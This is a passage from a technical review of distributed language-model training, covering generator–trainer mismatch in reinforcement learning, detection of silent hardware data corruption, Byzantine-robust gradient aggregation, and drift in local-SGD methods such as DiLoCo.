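Weights on single tokens also fail to correct for the generator reaching different partial answers than the trainer would have, because they adjust only the choice of the next token. Weighting each whole answer by the product of its tokens' ratios would correct this too, but the weights would be so uneven that almost all the data would be wasted. Yu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even at the smallest level of artificial noise they tested, it would take about 10²⁷ answers to provide as much information as one properly sampled answer.

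### Numerics, low precision and stale weights

Three things cause the mismatch, and they need different remedies.

The first is numerical differences, which come from the kernels and order of addition described in the previous section. Batch-invariant kernels can remove these if both copies also use the same implementation of the model. In mixture-of-experts models, the two copies can also send a token to different experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that rounding explained most of the small gaps between the copies of such a model, while differences in expert selection made extreme gaps much more common. One remedy is to record which experts the generator used and make the trainer use the same ones. Another is to run both copies in the more precise FP16 format, but in their tests this worked barely better than making no correction.

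Developers also knowingly introduce mismatch when they store the generator's weights or KV cache in 8 or 4 bits to save memory and often time, while the trainer stays at 16 bits. The number of bits doesn't reliably predict the size of the mismatch. In one model with seven billion weights, an 8-bit KV cache caused an estimated mismatch of 0.52 nats per token. Keeping only the first layer's cache in the 16-bit BF16 format reduced this to 0.0037, because that layer's attention keys were unusually large and had large rounding errors in 8 bits. A Llama model with three billion weights had a mismatch of only about 0.01 even with 8-bit arithmetic in every layer.

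Gu and colleagues instead have the trainer compute its probabilities in the generator's low precision and apply updates to a 16-bit master copy of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights trained this way averaged 51.2 on mathematics tests, compared with 45.7 when only the generator used low precision and 52.1 when both copies used BF16. Training was 1.3 times as fast as in BF16.

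Stale weights are the third cause. In *asynchronous training*, the generator keeps producing text while the trainer updates the weights, so the generator's copy may be several versions old. Marek and Ryabinin point out that some agent tasks take hours or days, so different parts of one answer can come from different versions. No kernel can fix this, because the weights themselves differ. But the effect can be small. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' runs, weights up to eight versions old gave a mismatch of only 0.0028 nats per token, and asynchronous training completed about 1.6 times as many updates per hour.

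A correction that works for stale weights may fail for numerical error. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, limits how far a token's probability can move from its value when the generator wrote the answer. In one of Marek and Ryabinin's tests, this limit kept training stable even though the generator received new weights only every 64 steps. With an 8-bit generator, training collapsed despite the limit. They explain that the limit controls changes caused by learning, not numerical error.

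### Runs with and without exact equality

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without any correction for the mismatch between the generator and the trainer, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss spiked around step 318. Importance weighting kept training smooth, although the KL divergence between the two copies stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Training was also smooth in the third run, where the lab used its deterministic kernels to make the generator and trainer match bit for bit, which brought the KL divergence to zero.

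In a more extensive comparison, Zhong and colleagues built a generator that matches the trainer exactly and tested it against standard vLLM. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the reward with vLLM began to fall after step 280 and went from 0.574 to 0.255, while the reward with the exact generator reached 0.753. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that it can cause a collapse by itself.

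They then tested GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch of answers and limits them as PPO does. The limit depends on each token's original probability, which the trainer can recompute or the generator can record. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, exact matching kept the reward around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

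In the run with recomputed probabilities, a common warning sign, the KL divergence between the trainer's new and old probabilities, hardly moved during the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. This measure compares the trainer only with itself, so it may not reveal a disagreement with the generator. Operators should also record the difference between the two copies throughout training.

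Capping the token ratios and also rejecting answers with a large total mismatch gave results close to the exact version's. But Zhong and colleagues note that choosing the two limits is largely guesswork without an exact run for comparison.

### Why distillation tolerates more

*On-policy distillation* also trains a model, called the student, on its own answers, but a fixed teacher model scores every token. A token's update is proportional to the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. In the two-token example, if the teacher also gives 60% and 40%, every update is zero no matter which copy generated the answer. Once the student matches the teacher, a mismatch between the copies therefore no longer changes the student. This holds only if the student's probability comes from the trainer, not the generator.

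Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a student with seven billion weights for 200 steps with different generators. They counted a run as failed if the student's final KL divergence from its teacher on held-out problems was at least 20% higher than with the standard generator. They also tried some of the generators with GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, without any correction.

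| Generator | Mismatch (nats per token) | Distillation | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BF16 | 0.0008 | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Weights up to 8 versions old | 0.0028 | Passed | No result | No result |
| 8-bit, except first and last layers | 0.0099 | Passed | Broke | Passed |
| 4-bit (simulated), with first layer's cache in BF16 | 0.0485 | Passed | Broke | Broke |
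| Noise added to the weights | 0.097 | Passed | Broke | Broke |
| More noise | 0.184 | Passed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Still more noise | 0.39 | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| 8-bit in every layer | 0.64 | Failed | Broke | Broke |

Distillation tolerated over 200 times the standard mismatch, while REINFORCE broke at about 12 times and GRPO at about 60 times. These are the lowest levels at which each method broke in the tests, so the real thresholds may be lower. Most configurations had only one run. Even with the standard generator, the two reinforcement learning methods hadn't measurably improved the model by step 100, so the comparison shows how much mismatch damages a model but not how much slows its learning.

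The limit for one student doesn't apply to another. With an 8-bit generator or cache, a student with 1.5 billion weights had a mismatch of 0.36 to 0.39 and ended more than 400% further from its teacher than in its standard run. At a similar mismatch, the larger student ended about 23% further from its teacher, though its mismatch came from added noise.

Once an operator knows a student's mismatch limit, screening a new generator takes little compute. Yu, Wang and colleagues had each candidate generator write two answers to each of 16 problems, then rescored the answers with the standard generator. Checking six candidates took 24 minutes on one GPU, while one training run took about six hours on eight GPUs. The mismatch during training was up to 1.68 times the check's estimate, so the check needs a generous safety margin.

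### Whether exact equality is needed

Zhong and colleagues call for exact equality between the copies. Gu and colleagues reject this because they put the average slowdown at about twofold, and Marek and Ryabinin also consider it impractical. The experiments support only the weaker claim that uncorrected mismatch can ruin training, because a suitable correction can also prevent this, including in Zhong and colleagues' own tests. Exact equality is most useful for a reference run, where it helps an operator set the limits of a correction and rule out numerical mismatch as the cause of a collapse. It is impossible when the generator uses stale weights or lower precision than the trainer.

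The studies' results also differ on how dangerous it is to skip correction. The uncorrected runs by Yu, Zhao and colleagues didn't collapse on any of their three models. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model with 30 billion weights for 800 steps with an 8-bit generator and no correction, and training stayed stable. But they cite a Microsoft team whose runs diverged despite BF16 generation and efforts to reduce the mismatch.

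Marek and Ryabinin explain this by saying that a small bias needs more steps to build up. In their tests with artificial noise, training with clipped weights was stable at the lowest noise level, collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level, and collapsed after about 40 at the highest. But the number of steps can't be the only factor, because Zhong and colleagues' model of the same size began to fail after 280 steps with a BF16 generator. Zhong and colleagues allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones, and the two teams also scaled rewards differently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a short stable run is weak evidence that a longer one, or one with longer answers, will also be stable.

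## Detecting a corrupted copy during training

Large models learn in many copies at once, because a single machine would take far too long. In *synchronous data-parallel training*, every replica starts with the same weights but processes different text. Each computes a *gradient*, which lists how strongly the loss would rise if each weight increased. The replicas then average their gradients over the network, an operation called *all-reduce*, and each one uses the average to update its own weights. Equal weights and equal updates give equal weights, so the replicas should match after every step. (Other methods let replicas differ for a while between synchronizations.)

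Suppose three replicas hold 2.00 for some weight and compute gradients of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each replica subtracts 0.10 and ends at 1.90. The table shows what happens if a defective chip makes an error on the second replica.

| Error on the second replica | Average gradient | Weights afterwards | Do the weights match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.90, 1.90, 1.90 | Yes |
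| Before averaging, its gradient becomes 3.0 instead of 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.45, 1.45, 1.45 | Yes |
| After averaging, it subtracts 0.20 instead of 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.90, 1.80, 1.90 | No |

Comparing replicas' weights can't catch an error made before averaging, because every replica receives the same wrong average. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) give this as a reason not to rely on checksums of the weights.

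Comparing the replicas' weights can catch an error made after gradient averaging, even many steps later. In the example, all three replicas subtract the same amount at the next step, so the second stays 0.10 below the others. But the comparison should not be delayed too long, because the second replica now computes its gradients from wrong weights, and those gradients enter the average used to update every replica.

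The check also requires each replica to do the whole update itself. Some training systems save memory by having each machine update one part of the weights and send the result to the others. A wrong update then also reaches every machine.

### Hash checks between replicas

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks used while training two coding models on 6,144 and 2,048 GPUs. Poolside periodically hashed the weights of every replica to check that they were bit-identical. Rounding differences between the replicas' gradients don't cause false alarms, because all replicas receive the same average and only the update after averaging has to be deterministic.

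The checks exposed two bugs in that update. Poolside's optimizer, Muon, uses a series of matrix multiplications to turn the averaged gradient into an update, and some of its kernels gave varying results, so the engineers switched to deterministic ones. The other bug was in the code that saves checkpoints, which had converted some optimizer settings to 64-bit numbers on one replica while the others used 32-bit numbers. Either bug could have caused a slow, hard-to-trace drift.

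Poolside also describes a hardware fault in which one machine did its arithmetic wrongly and the length of the overall gradient peaked at about a million. The machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to smaller activations. It isn't clear how much the hashes helped. An error that large in the overall gradient probably occurred before averaging, where hashes of the weights wouldn't show it, although the machine could also have made errors in its updates.

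### Finding the faulty replica

If two replicas have different hashes, at least one is wrong, but the hashes don't show which. With three replicas, if two match, the third is the faulty one, assuming at most one is faulty. The replica that differs isn't always less accurate, since the replica with 64-bit settings had the more precise numbers.

If one replica differs from the rest, an operator can repair it by copying the weights and optimizer state from one of the others. This makes the replicas match again, but it doesn't undo the effect of any bad gradients the faulty replica has already contributed. To undo that, the operator has to return to a checkpoint from before the fault.

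An operator can detect errors that occur before averaging by giving two replicas the same data and comparing their results. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that does this when a training run behaves strangely. The system restarts the run from a recent checkpoint, divides the replicas into two sets, and feeds both sets the same batch. It then compares hashes at the points where one group of layers passes its results to the next. Comparing the hashes slows training by only 3%.

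A mismatch identifies a small group of suspect machines, which ByteDance removes before resuming training within an hour. Engineers then replay the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy group, which serves as the third replica, and look for the first result that differs. Checking after every kernel would make the whole job take almost eight times as long, so they confine the detailed search to the suspects. ByteDance has handled 40 incidents this way.

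The method needs deterministic training, which changed ByteDance's step time by less than 0.01%. This adds far less overhead than the batch-invariant kernels described earlier, probably because a training job, unlike a public service, can keep its batch shapes fixed.

Replaying the original job matters because many defects appear only with particular operations and numbers. Among 23 defective GPUs, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports that offline tests missed about 30%. Even at the lower rate, testing machines before a run isn't enough. It also can't catch later wear, and about 40% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared around a year after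 deployment.

### What faulty hardware does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and ran identical, deterministic training on both, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

When the researchers reset the faulty node's weights to the healthy node's after every step, the error in its gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's length. Without the resets, the two nodes' weights drifted apart while their training losses stayed nearly identical. Most nodes drifted at about the same rate, even though some made errors far more often than others. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that changing a single weight early in training can lead two copies to different solutions. One node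 matched its healthy node for 450 steps and then drifted quickly.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. On OpenbookQA, the loss curves from all the faulty nodes looked identical to the healthy node's. Some faulty nodes produced models that gave exactly the same answers as the healthy node's model, but the rest produced models that disagreed with it on 14% to 17% of questions. Changing the order of the training data caused slightly more disagreement, 18.7%, so the corruption acted much like a new random seed on this task. On CosmosQA, however, one faulty node's loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and its model had an accuracy of zero, compared with 90.8% for the healthy node's model.

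Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the hardware was working correctly. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study of real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is. This may help explain why the same kind of fault can be harmless in one run and ruin another.

Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one node. In a data-parallel run, averaging with uncorrupted replicas would dilute a small error, but a huge or infinite value would still ruin the average for every replica.

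### Catching an error before it spreads

Repeating every calculation on a second machine would catch many of these errors, but it would double the amount of computation. Several other methods repeat only part of the work.

Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step only if it looks suspicious. They trained LLaMA-style models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU and deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its digits. In the initial tests, only flips in the exponent measurably raised the loss. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did the most damage.

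Developers usually guard against large gradients by *clipping*, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. This reduced the damage from most spikes, but it fails if the length becomes infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by its length, so an infinite length makes the multiplier zero. In a data-parallel run, every replica's work on that step would be lost.

Altenbernd and colleagues' detector measures the typical size of the weight update at each step and flags the step if that size jumps unusually far from the previous one. The training program then repeats the flagged step. For the largest model, injected faults raised the loss on held-out text from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The two smaller models also recovered fully. Detection slowed training by about 1%.

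These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers injected faults into the two operations where faults did the most damage. They also switched the faults off when repeating a step, whereas a chip with a lasting defect could make the same error again. Because the detector is designed to find harmful updates, it would miss many small errors that make a copy diverge without raising its loss.

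*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of methods in data-parallel training on six GPUs, training Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights. The size of an error's immediate effect was a poor guide to its lasting damage. Errors in attention's queries and keys, which determine how much weight each earlier token gets, changed the loss only a little at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded.

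Their system therefore always computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other forward-pass errors, it checks whether a layer's output has grown by an unusual factor compared with the same layer on other replicas. If either check raises an alarm, the system discards the gradients and repeats the step.

One method multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ (32,768) before the backward pass and divides the gradient by the same number before the update. This leaves a correct gradient unchanged but makes bit flips less harmful. For example, flipping one particular exponent bit from 0 to 1 in a BF16 gradient of 0.00001 multiplies the gradient by 65,536, giving about 0.66. With scaling, the gradient is stored as about 0.33, and that bit is already 1. Flipping it then divides the number by 65,536, so the gradient nearly vanishes, which is a far smaller error.

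The researchers injected 813 faults in each run and measured *perplexity*, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text.

| Numbers corrupted per fault | Protection | Rise in perplexity, Llama | Rise in perplexity, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4.04 | 5.43 |
| 10 | TrainSDC | About 0 | About 0 |
| 100,000 | None | Training failed | Training failed |
| 100,000 | TrainSDC | 0.17 | 0.18 |

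The protection slowed training by 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. With the larger faults, the final weights still differed from those of a fault-free run by 0.15% and 0.11%. Here too, the faults were switched off when a step was repeated.

Some of the duplicate work needs no extra computation because large training jobs already compute many activations twice. They discard activations after the forward pass to save memory, then recompute them for the backward pass. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this repetition to check for errors. Lei and colleagues do the same by comparing short fingerprints of the two results.

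For matrix multiplications that happen only once, Lei and colleagues use a checksum. Adding up each row of the product AB should give the same totals as multiplying A by the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. B's row sums are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If a fault changed the 22 to 26, the first row would add up to 45 and no longer match the 41 calculated from B's row sums.

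Ma and colleagues couldn't get reliable results from checksums on their faulty nodes. One difficulty is that 16-bit rounding makes the totals differ even without a fault. Lei and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the product while the GPU still holds it in 32 bits, and they repeat a suspicious calculation before reporting a fault. Over 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training, their system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86%. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one detected incident every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Google of one every week or two when training Gemini.

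Ma and colleagues suggest a *shadow replica*, an extra replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step so that the system can compare their gradients before averaging. Unlike recomputation on the same chip, this can catch a defect that always gives the same wrong answer. They didn't test it, and it could be slow to find rare faults. With 100 replicas, the shadow checks each one about once every 100 steps. If a defective replica makes an error in one step out of 1,000, the shadow would take about 100,000 steps on average to catch one. After a mismatch, the system would also need a third calculation to show which of the two replicas was wrong.

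### When gradients disagree

*Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that replicas can be inconsistent even if their weights match after every step. The replicas' losses and gradients may differ before averaging, and the average hides the difference. The paper proposes measuring the spread of the losses and of the gradients' lengths, and the average cosine between gradients.

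The test used a model with one billion weights, fine-tuned on eight processors. The spread of the losses and gradient lengths was smallest when all the replicas used the same seed and largest when each used a different one. The paper claims that the gradient directions also became less aligned, but it shows no cosine results.

Replicas process different text, so their gradients should differ, and most of the difference looks like ordinary variation rather than a fault. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that all replicas share and a batch-specific part that is twice as long and unrelated to the others. The expected cosine between the gradients of two healthy replicas is then about 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging the gradients reduces the batch-specific variation. One replica's gradient has a cosine of about 0.45 with the shared part, while the average of eight has a cosine of about 0.82.

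The different seeds may also have caused a real mistake in dividing the data. Normally, all replicas shuffle the dataset identically and each takes a different eighth. If each shuffles it differently and then takes an eighth, some examples go to several replicas and about a third go to none, since (7/8)⁸ is 0.34. An operator could detect this more easily by logging which examples each replica used.

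An operator could still use Li and colleagues' measures as an alarm for when one replica suddenly differs from the others by much more than usual. To check whether that replica is faulty, the operator can give it and another replica the same batch and random numbers. With deterministic arithmetic, any remaining difference comes from a fault.

### Deliberate corruption

An attacker who controls a node can choose its gradient to do as much damage as possible. Researchers call a node that may send anything *Byzantine*. *Byzantine-robust aggregation* replaces the average of the nodes' gradients with a rule that limits how far a minority of such nodes can move the result. One simple rule takes the median of the gradients separately for each weight.

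Suppose four honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a weight, and a malicious node sends −50. The average is −9.16, which would push the weight far in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.05, and it would still be 1.0 if the malicious node sent −50,000. But using the median requires an honest majority, because three malicious nodes out of five could set it to any value.

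The median protects less well when honest gradients vary more. If the honest nodes send −2, 0, 1 and 5, their average is 1. A malicious node that sends −2 makes the median 0, so the weight doesn't move. This value doesn't look suspicious, since an honest node sent the same one. An attacker can repeat such small pushes at every step.

The median can also remove useful information when nobody is attacking. Suppose only one of five nodes has text in a rare language, and its gradient for some weight is 5 while the others send 0. The average is 1, but the median is 0, so the text in that language has no effect on the weight's update. Separate training runs already tend to disagree on rare inputs, and a robust rule like the median could make a model worse on them.

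No rule can solve this using the gradients alone. The right answer is 1 if the fifth node is honest and 0 if it is malicious, but the five gradients are the same in both cases. Any rule must therefore give the same result in both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. It needs other information, such as knowledge of the node's data.

Comparisons with a median miss many small errors, even when all the replicas draw from the same data. Xia and colleagues' check on layer outputs compares each replica with the median of the others. Tested by itself, it raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps for either model. It detected 41 of 48 large faults for Llama and 32 of 48 for Qwen, but only 17 of 48 small faults for Llama and 7 of 48 for Qwen. The faults were random bit flips, and the check only raised an alarm without changing how the gradients were combined, so the results don't measure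 how well median aggregation resists an attack. However, an attacker who knew the check's threshold could stay below it.

An operator who controls the data can instead audit nodes by repeating some of their steps on a trusted machine. If the operator checks a random 1% of a node's steps, a node that cheats in 100 steps has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that cheats in 500 has less than a 1% chance. The trusted machine needs the same data, so this method won't work if the nodes belong to hospitals that can't share patient records. Unless the machine can also reproduce an honest node's arithmetic exactly, the operator has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes within that tolerance.

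## Training copies apart and recombining them

Synchronous training keeps replicas identical by averaging their gradients at every step, which is practical only if the machines have very fast links. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) estimate that training a language model with one billion weights on 25 billion tokens of text this way would take 0.67 hours if data moved between the machines instantly, but 109 hours over a link of one gigabit per second.

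Developers who want to use machines in several places can train copies of a model separately for a while and then combine their weights. The copies diverge while they train apart. How hard the divergence is to undo depends mainly on how long they train separately, how different their data is, and whether they started from the same weights.

### Local training step by step

Researchers call a copy and the machines that train it a *worker*. One round of local training goes as follows:

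1. Every worker starts with the same weights.
2. Each worker trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the weights it had at the start of the round. The result is its *outer gradient*.
4. The workers average their outer gradients.
5. An *outer optimizer* uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round. All workers begin the next round from the result.

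Suppose three workers start a round with a weight at 2.00 and end with it at 1.90, 1.70 and 1.80. Their outer gradients are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, which average 0.20. With an outer learning rate of 1, the new shared weight is 1.80, the average of the workers' final values. With an outer learning rate of 0.5, it is 1.90.

Plain averaging is the basis of *federated averaging*, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Researchers mostly used it for small models on phones and similar devices, where it also lets the data stay local. DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. Its outer optimizer uses momentum, so part of each update carries over into the next round.

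The 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronizes a few layers at a time and compresses the outer gradients to four bits per weight. In a run on 250 billion tokens, it matched synchronous training's loss of 2.45, while the workers exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. Its model scored slightly higher than the synchronously trained one on two multiple-choice tests and about two points lower on a third.

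Different layers synchronize at different times, so the workers' complete copies don't match at any point after training begins. The hash checks that work for synchronous replicas would report a mismatch every time. An operator instead has to measure how far apart the copies are and decide how much difference is normal.

### How drift changes the result

*Drift* is the growing difference between copies that train separately from a shared starting point. If the copies train on different data, drift can change where training ends up, even in a model with a single weight x. For example, one copy minimizes (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1, and the other minimizes 2(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. Their gradients, x − 1 and 4(x + 1), sum to zero at the joint optimum, x = −0.6.

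If each worker trains to its own optimum, the average of their results is 0. The two losses add up to 2.5 there, compared with 1.6 at −0.6. Averaging gives a higher total loss because it weights both workers equally, although the second worker's loss has four times the curvature of the first's.

If each worker reaches its own optimum in every round, adding more rounds doesn't help, but making them shorter does. The table shows where the shared weight settles after many rounds of plain averaging with a learning rate of 0.1.

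| Local steps per round (H) | Shared weight settles at |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.600 |
| 2 | −0.542 |
| 5 | −0.385 |
| 10 | −0.208 |
| 50 | −0.003 |

Changing the outer learning rate doesn't move these endpoints. The shared weight stops changing when the outer gradients cancel, and the outer learning rate only affects how quickly that happens. Lowering the workers' learning rate does help, but training then needs more rounds. With 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten local steps per round lead to −0.556, because the workers don't move as far before they average.

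Some methods correct the direction of the local steps instead. SCAFFOLD, by Karimireddy and colleagues, adds a correction to each worker's gradient, equal to the average gradient minus that worker's own. At the joint optimum, x = −0.6, the first worker's gradient is −1.6 and the second's is 1.6, so the average is 0. The first worker adds 1.6 and the second subtracts 1.6. Both corrected gradients are zero, so neither worker leaves the optimum, however large H is. In a real network, each worker has to estimate these gradients from limited data, so the correction is less exact.

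Workers that run at different speeds cause a separate bias. If the first worker takes four steps for every step the second takes, its weaker pull counts four times, and the shared weight settles near 0 when the learning rate is very small. FedNova, another federated method, removes this bias by scaling each update according to how much local training produced it.

Copies can also drift when their data comes from the same source, because each worker draws different examples. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) analyse this case for simple bowl-shaped losses in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*. In their bound on the error, the part caused by drift is proportional to H and to the square of the local learning rate, so if H doubles, dividing the local learning rate by about 1.4 keeps that part the same. They also find that a higher outer learning rate can make up for a local learning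 rate that is too low, but no change to the outer update can make up for one that is too high.

### Choosing the number of local steps

A small H means the copies communicate often, and Douillard and colleagues point out that it also makes the outer gradients small and noisy. If H is too large, the copies drift too far apart. They kept the total amount of training text fixed for each model size and measured the loss on held-out text. All the results for H = 30 and H = 100 came from the streaming version.

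| Weights in the model | Synchronous | H = 30, two workers | H = 100, two workers | H = 100, four workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| 300 million | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| 1 billion | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | Not tested | 2.26 | Not tested |

The penalty for training copies apart shrinks as the models grow. It rises with the number of workers, though, and the scaling comparison used at most four. The workers also trained on the same kind of text, so the figures don't apply to sites with very different data.

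H doesn't have to stay fixed. The learning rate usually falls during training, so the copies move less per step and can go longer without contact. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, adjust H after each round using two measurements. One is the average squared length of the workers' outer gradients, which shows how far they have moved. The other shows how much of that movement survives averaging:

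C = number of workers × (length of the average outer gradient)² / average squared length

For two workers, C is 2 if their outer gradients are identical, 1 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are exactly opposite. The program shortens the next round if the workers have moved unusually far for the learning rate or if C has fallen well below its normal value. If both look normal, it tries a longer round. This only requires the workers to exchange a few extra numbers. He et al. report 27% fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo and a slightly better training loss.

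Changing H can require changes to other settings. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) finds that with plain averaging, the best local learning rate stays about the same when H changes. With momentum in the outer optimizer, as in DiLoCo, both the local and the outer learning rate may need to change. A longer round also lets the workers' optimizer states drift apart, since Adam keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Jovanović and colleagues average these states along with the weights, while some other methods leave them local.

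### How far the copies drift in language models

Douillard and colleagues measured the cosine between the workers' outer gradients. It was about 0.1 early on, close to 0 for most of training, and about −0.1 at the end, so the workers' updates were nearly orthogonal and, by the end, slightly opposed. The cosine was lower in larger models, but at every model size it was clearly higher in the first layer than in the rest.

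Workers can be learning compatible things even when the cosine between their outer gradients is near zero. Each outer gradient contains some progress that all the workers share and a lot of noise from the particular examples each one saw. With millions of weights, the noise can make up nearly all of the gradient's length. Averaging two equally long outer gradients at right angles leaves a vector 71% as long as either one, because the noise partly cancels while the shared progress remains.

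The averaged copy is better than the individual copies. In one experiment with a 500-million-weight model, the first worker's copy had a loss of 2.77, the average of the workers' copies had 2.68, and the shared weights maintained by the outer optimizer had 2.67. The shared weights are therefore the best of the three to deploy. Their accuracies on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, were within 0.06 points of each other, so that test alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

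Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, offer a possible explanation. A direction in weight space is *sharp* if a small move along it changes the loss a lot. They derive an approximate formula for how far a worker strays from the average along a direction with curvature λ, after H steps with learning rate η:

variance of the gap ∝ noise × [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + … + (1 − ηλ)²⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾]

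The sum is smaller in sharp directions, because the steep loss pulls workers back when they drift. But gradients are also noisier in those directions, and the noise usually has the larger effect. For example, take curvatures of 1 and 10, noise variance proportional to the curvature, a learning rate of 0.05 and five local steps. The formula makes the variance about 3.2 times as large in the sharp direction. A gap of a given size also raises the loss ten times as much there, so disagreement between workers adds about 32 times as much loss in that direction. Averaging the workers removes much of this added loss.

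In experiments on three small networks, the gaps between workers did lie mostly along the sharpest directions. Dimlioglu and colleagues then split the averaged updates into two parts. Training stalled when they kept only the part in the sharp directions, but continued almost normally when they kept only the rest. So the workers differed most in the directions where the updates contributed least to training. These experiments used four workers and five local steps, and nobody has shown that the same holds for a large language model with H = 100.

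### Drift on an unreliable network

In the tests so far, workers always finished their rounds. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet, mostly on volunteers' consumer GPUs. The run lasted 40 days and covered 500 billion tokens. Volunteers connected and disconnected their 330 nodes whenever they liked, and the organizers, Pluralis Research, ran additional nodes.

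The organizers divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each stage to several nodes. Each node held only part of the model, so the replicas that could drift apart were copies of one stage. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

The nodes kept training while the averaging ran in the background. When the average came back, each node took the difference between it and the weights the node had sent, and added that difference to its current weights. Overwriting the current weights with the average would have erased whatever the node had learned in the meantime. Suppose a node sends 2.00 for some weight and has moved to 2.05 by the time the average comes back as 1.80. It adds 1.80 − 2.00 = −0.20 and continues from 1.85.

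Drift also affected how the system routed work. In synchronous training, one replica can process a batch and another can compute its gradient, because their weights are the same. In Agora, the second replica would have computed the gradient for slightly different weights, so the system always sent the gradient calculation back to the node that had processed the batch.

A node that joined late also had outdated weights. For its first 400 steps, it received averaged weights without contributing its own, long enough to refresh every weight once. For the next 100 steps, it processed text to rebuild its optimizer's running averages. Avraham and colleagues saw no jumps in the loss when nodes finished this process. An operator could use the same procedure to bring back a replica that has been offline, as long as the replica hasn't learned anything worth keeping.

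They saved the weights every 500 steps and measured drift as each weight's variance across the replicas of a stage. The variance grew linearly with the number of steps since the last averaging, as expected if the replicas drift at random, because the variances of independent random steps add up. If different data had pulled the replicas steadily in different directions, the variance would have grown with the square of the number of steps.

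In the stage examined most closely, the variance jumped near steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, when many contributors failed to complete the averaging. Each time, the next successful averaging removed the extra variance, and Avraham and colleagues report that the jumps had no measurable effect on the training loss. A stage run entirely on the organizers' nodes had no such jumps.

This is good evidence that training can survive a short failure, but it probably understates the drift. The saved weights came only from the organizers' nodes, which were 4 of the 16 in that stage. The contributors' nodes missed more averages, so they were likely further apart. The loss also wavered around step 40,000, when many contributors left at once, and took a few thousand steps to recover. This coincided with one of the jumps in variance, so the drift may have contributed.

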